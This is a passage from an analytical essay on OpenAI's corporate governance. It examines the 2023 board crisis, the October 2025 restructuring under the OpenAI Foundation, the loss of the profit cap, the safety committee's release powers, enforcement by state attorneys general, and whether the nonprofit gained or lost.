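In the Platformer piece, Casey Newton cautioned against blaming the nonprofit structure too quickly. But he thought the board "was never going to win", even if it had communicated well, because Altman was popular and ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit an afterthought for the staff. The structure may also have caused some of the board's mistakes. The Harvard chapter speculates that directors with no shareholders to answer to, and little contact with daily work, misjudged how employees and Microsoft would react.

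If the structure was the main problem, a board that had published its evidence on Friday and lined up a willing successor would still have lost most of its staff. If execution was the main problem, that board would have kept enough of them to continue. Several records could help to decide between the two:

- Employees' messages from that weekend, which might show whether they were asking for reasons or mostly worrying about the sale.
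- The times of the signatures, which would show how many people signed before they knew about Microsoft's promise of jobs.
- Microsoft's supply contract, which would show whether it could lawfully have cut off OpenAI's computing power.
- The directors' own plans, which would show whether they had foreseen a mass resignation and had any answer to it.

The best evidence available now comes from Sutskever and Murati, who didn't need the board to explain its decision. Sutskever had written the memo, and Murati had her own complaints about Altman's honesty. Both signed the letter to bring him back, Sutskever in the hope of saving the company. So by Monday, knowing the full case against Altman was not enough to keep even the memo's author on the board's side. This favours the structural explanation, but not decisively. Both signed after employees had begun threatening to leave, and employees might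 not have started doing so if they had read the memo on Friday.

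## How far OpenAI's 2025 structure answers the problem

In 2023, OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but couldn't run the company without its staff and Microsoft. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the legal structure that had given the directors their power. Three weeks earlier, Hobart (2025) had written about OpenAI again in *OpenAI as an Infrastructure Fund*. That issue's public page gives the title but not the argument, and his known writing doesn't assess the restructuring, so the test below applies the mechanisms from 2023 and is not his view.

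OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, while the nonprofit did charitable work in health care, education and science. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, had opened a review in October 2024. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she represents a charity's beneficiaries under state law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". She and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, and OpenAI agreed in May 2025.

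Investors also had leverage over the restructuring. Microsoft could block it, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, and consented in return for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported that $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing it. The attorneys general won concessions in much the same way, because OpenAI wanted their consent before going ahead. They gave up much of that leverage when they signed, though they can still sue.

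### Where the money goes now

OpenAI abolished the profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds ordinary shares in the company, and OpenAI says all stockholders share proportionally in any increase in value. The Foundation started with about 26%, which OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* valued at roughly $130 billion. That implies the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest.

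The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

In the earlier example of a $10 million investment that grew to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit received $500 million because of the cap. Without a cap, the investor keeps everything, and the Foundation earns money only from its own shares.

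The Foundation can still get more under the new structure than under the old one if OpenAI does only moderately well. In a simplified example where a company's only outside money is that $10 million, the old rule gives the first $1 billion of proceeds to the investor and the rest to the nonprofit. The new rule gives the nonprofit 26% of all proceeds.

| Total proceeds | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
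|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $0 | $78 million |
| $1.5 billion | $500 million | $390 million |
| $10 billion | $9 billion | $2.6 billion |

The two rules pay the same when proceeds reach

$1 billion ÷ 0.74 ≈ $1.35 billion.

Above that point the nonprofit does worse without the cap, and the gap keeps growing. With a cap of nine times, the break-even point falls to about $122 million, so the change costs the nonprofit more on money from later investors. This simplified model leaves out the warrant, the small stake the nonprofit reportedly held before, and any dilution from new shares. The nonprofit has given up the most in the case the cap was meant for, where AGI makes OpenAI extremely profitable.

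### What the Foundation controls

The Foundation holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, the Foundation keeps these powers as long as it holds the stock, and its own board decides whether to give up the stock.

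Shareholders can remove directors as well, by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by three lawyers and advocates and a former OpenAI employee, objects that this lets investors punish directors who care too much about the mission. The threat looks weak for now. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the proportion of the other shares needed is

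66.7% ÷ 74% ≈ 90%.

Microsoft could block the director's removal by itself, and the Foundation would choose any replacement. But the Foundation's protection weakens as OpenAI issues new shares. By 2026 the Foundation's stake had fallen to about 22.5%, which lowers the figure to 86%.

A bigger weakness is that the two boards had almost the same members. At the start, only one Foundation director, Zico Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to raise that number to two. The California agreement lets it do this by taking an existing director off the company's board instead of recruiting someone new. The directors who sit on both boards have to supervise themselves. They must attend annual training on their separate duties, which the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

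The company's directors may weigh profit against the mission on most questions, but they must consider only the mission on safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticizes this rule for not expressly covering other decisions where money and mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. The committee can order changes or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI's safety and security actions. The scope of the committee's authority depends partly on a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain wrote its statement.

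These terms partly fix the problem Toner described, that directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the information its directors regularly get, but he won't see anything management leaves out of their papers. Not For Private Gain calls for the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts. The company must lend the Foundation employees free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on how many it reasonably needs. The Foundation could therefore probably get the staff if it insisted, though they would still work for the company they were checking.

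It is unclear whether the committee has ever halted a release. The California agreement requires the company to report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission, but doesn't require the committee to publish its decisions.

### Who can enforce the terms

Before 2025 the attorneys general could sue a charity's directors for neglecting their duties, and now they can also enforce specific promises. In California, members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker rights for its special stock, or a headquarters outside California. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and disputes go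 to a court in San Francisco.

The notice period gives the attorney general time to prepare a lawsuit, but no veto. The outcome would depend largely on who held the office and how much they wanted to fight one of the state's largest companies.

Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued to enforce the charity's original purpose himself. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to PBS's *Jury sides with OpenAI*, and Musk said he would appeal. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. The verdict therefore did not settle whether the conversion was proper, and the attorneys general remain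 the most important enforcers.

### A repeat of 2023

Suppose the committee halts a model that OpenAI expects to earn billions, a few months before the company goes public. The timing is realistic, since AP (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a public offering. In November Brockman said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By December the target was the first half of 2027.

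Employees would again have a share sale to worry about. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026), published by Augment, a marketplace for private-company shares, counts more than 600 sellers, about 75 of whom reached the limit of $30 million each. People who have already sold that much have less reason to panic over a delay, and they can also afford to resign. Colleagues who joined later or sold little would be in roughly the same position as OpenAI's staff in November 2023.

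The staff would probably be less angry about a halted model than about the firing of a popular chief executive, though, and the committee could explain its reasons to them, which they might share. A mass resignation over a two-month delay seems unlikely, but many researchers might leave if the committee halted OpenAI's main model indefinitely while competitors released theirs.

Investors could refuse to put in more money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that weak demand had forced OpenAI to lower its target from $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, which it wanted in September, to up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. A company struggling to raise money would find it hard to announce that its next product is on hold. SoftBank has also shown that an investor can make its money conditional on a change to OpenAI's governance.

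Microsoft has probably lost some of its power as a supplier. Fortune (2025) reported that under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services but was no longer tied to Microsoft alone. The two companies changed their deal again in late April 2026, according to Paul Smalera, who writes for Augment. If OpenAI can buy computing power elsewhere, no single supplier can shut it down by switching off its servers. But OpenAI still needs products to sell so that it can pay for what it has ordered, so a halt could cause a cash crisis even if no supplier made a threat.

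The attorneys general could sue if the directors overruled the committee to protect the share price, but they could not force engineers to stay or investors to provide money. The 2023 crisis ended with a change of directors. If that happened again, the new directors could lift the halt using the same legal powers as the old ones. California's list of events that require 21 days' notice doesn't include a change of Foundation directors. Delaware's agreement calls for advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover it.

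The rule that directors may consider only the mission does help them here. When an investor complains about lost profits, the directors can reply that the law forbids them to take this into account. Investors' threats are then less useful, because the directors may not lawfully give in to them.

But the most effective argument in 2023 was about OpenAI's survival. It won over Sutskever, and a director could easily believe that a ruined OpenAI helps nobody and leaves AGI to less careful competitors. The rule allows this argument because it is about the mission. A sincere director could therefore lift a halt under pressure from staff and investors without breaking any promise to the attorneys general. It would be very hard to prove in court that a director had really been thinking about money.

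### Did the nonprofit gain or lose?

Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, thinks the attorneys general achieved a great deal. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview, he contrasts the result with the "flagrant misappropriation" that OpenAI first proposed, which would have made the nonprofit a minority shareholder with no say over safety. Instead, the nonprofit can choose the company's directors and stop a release, and regulators have a written agreement they can enforce in court. He and his co-authors think that regular meetings and reporting could produce more public oversight in practice than the old structure did.

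They describe the nonprofit's new powers as "a significant downgrade" from managing the business directly, and Whitmer calls the loss of exclusive control over AGI "poignant". OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, but the October 2025 terms extended Microsoft's rights to cover it.

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most of OpenAI's future profits belonged to the nonprofit before the conversion. He estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion, and thinks a plausible case exists for over $500 billion, even if its control is as strong as before, which he doubts. He accepts that the Foundation still has a great deal of equity.

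His lower figure is bold but possible. A loss of $250 billion on top of the $130 billion the Foundation kept would make its old claim worth $380 billion, or about three quarters of the company's value at the time. The higher figure would make the claim worth more than the whole company, so it can be right only if investors were greatly undervaluing OpenAI. The valuation OpenAI sought a year later suggests they may have been. But nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the loss properly, because the company has disclosed neither the final caps nor the size of the warrant. If the caps were going to rise by 20% a year, as the press had reported, the nonprofit's old claim was worth less than it seemed.

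Whitmer and Mowshowitz disagree less than their language suggests, because Whitmer mostly compares the deal with the plan it replaced, while Mowshowitz compares it with the rights the nonprofit held before. On money, Mowshowitz's comparison is better, because a charity that owns something valuable shouldn't get credit for losing less of it than its managers first proposed.

Control is harder to judge, because the nonprofit's old powers failed when its directors used them. Robert Weissman, a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calls the Foundation's control "illusory" because the nonprofit has never imposed its values on the business. He overlooks its attempt in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, though Altman's return within days rather supports Weissman's view. A narrower power over releases, with two attorneys general watching, may well be easier to use than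 the power to dismiss a popular chief executive.

The Foundation's control over OpenAI will matter little if the people who hold it don't want to use it. Not For Private Gain points out that the warrant gives the Foundation a financial reason to prefer speed, since it pays only if the shares rise tenfold in time. If the directors who sit on both boards mainly favour the business, the Foundation's special stock, which lets it appoint directors, could also keep Microsoft and other large shareholders from replacing them, much as special voting shares protect the founders of other technology companies. After a public offering, the new shareholders would have little power to replace them either.
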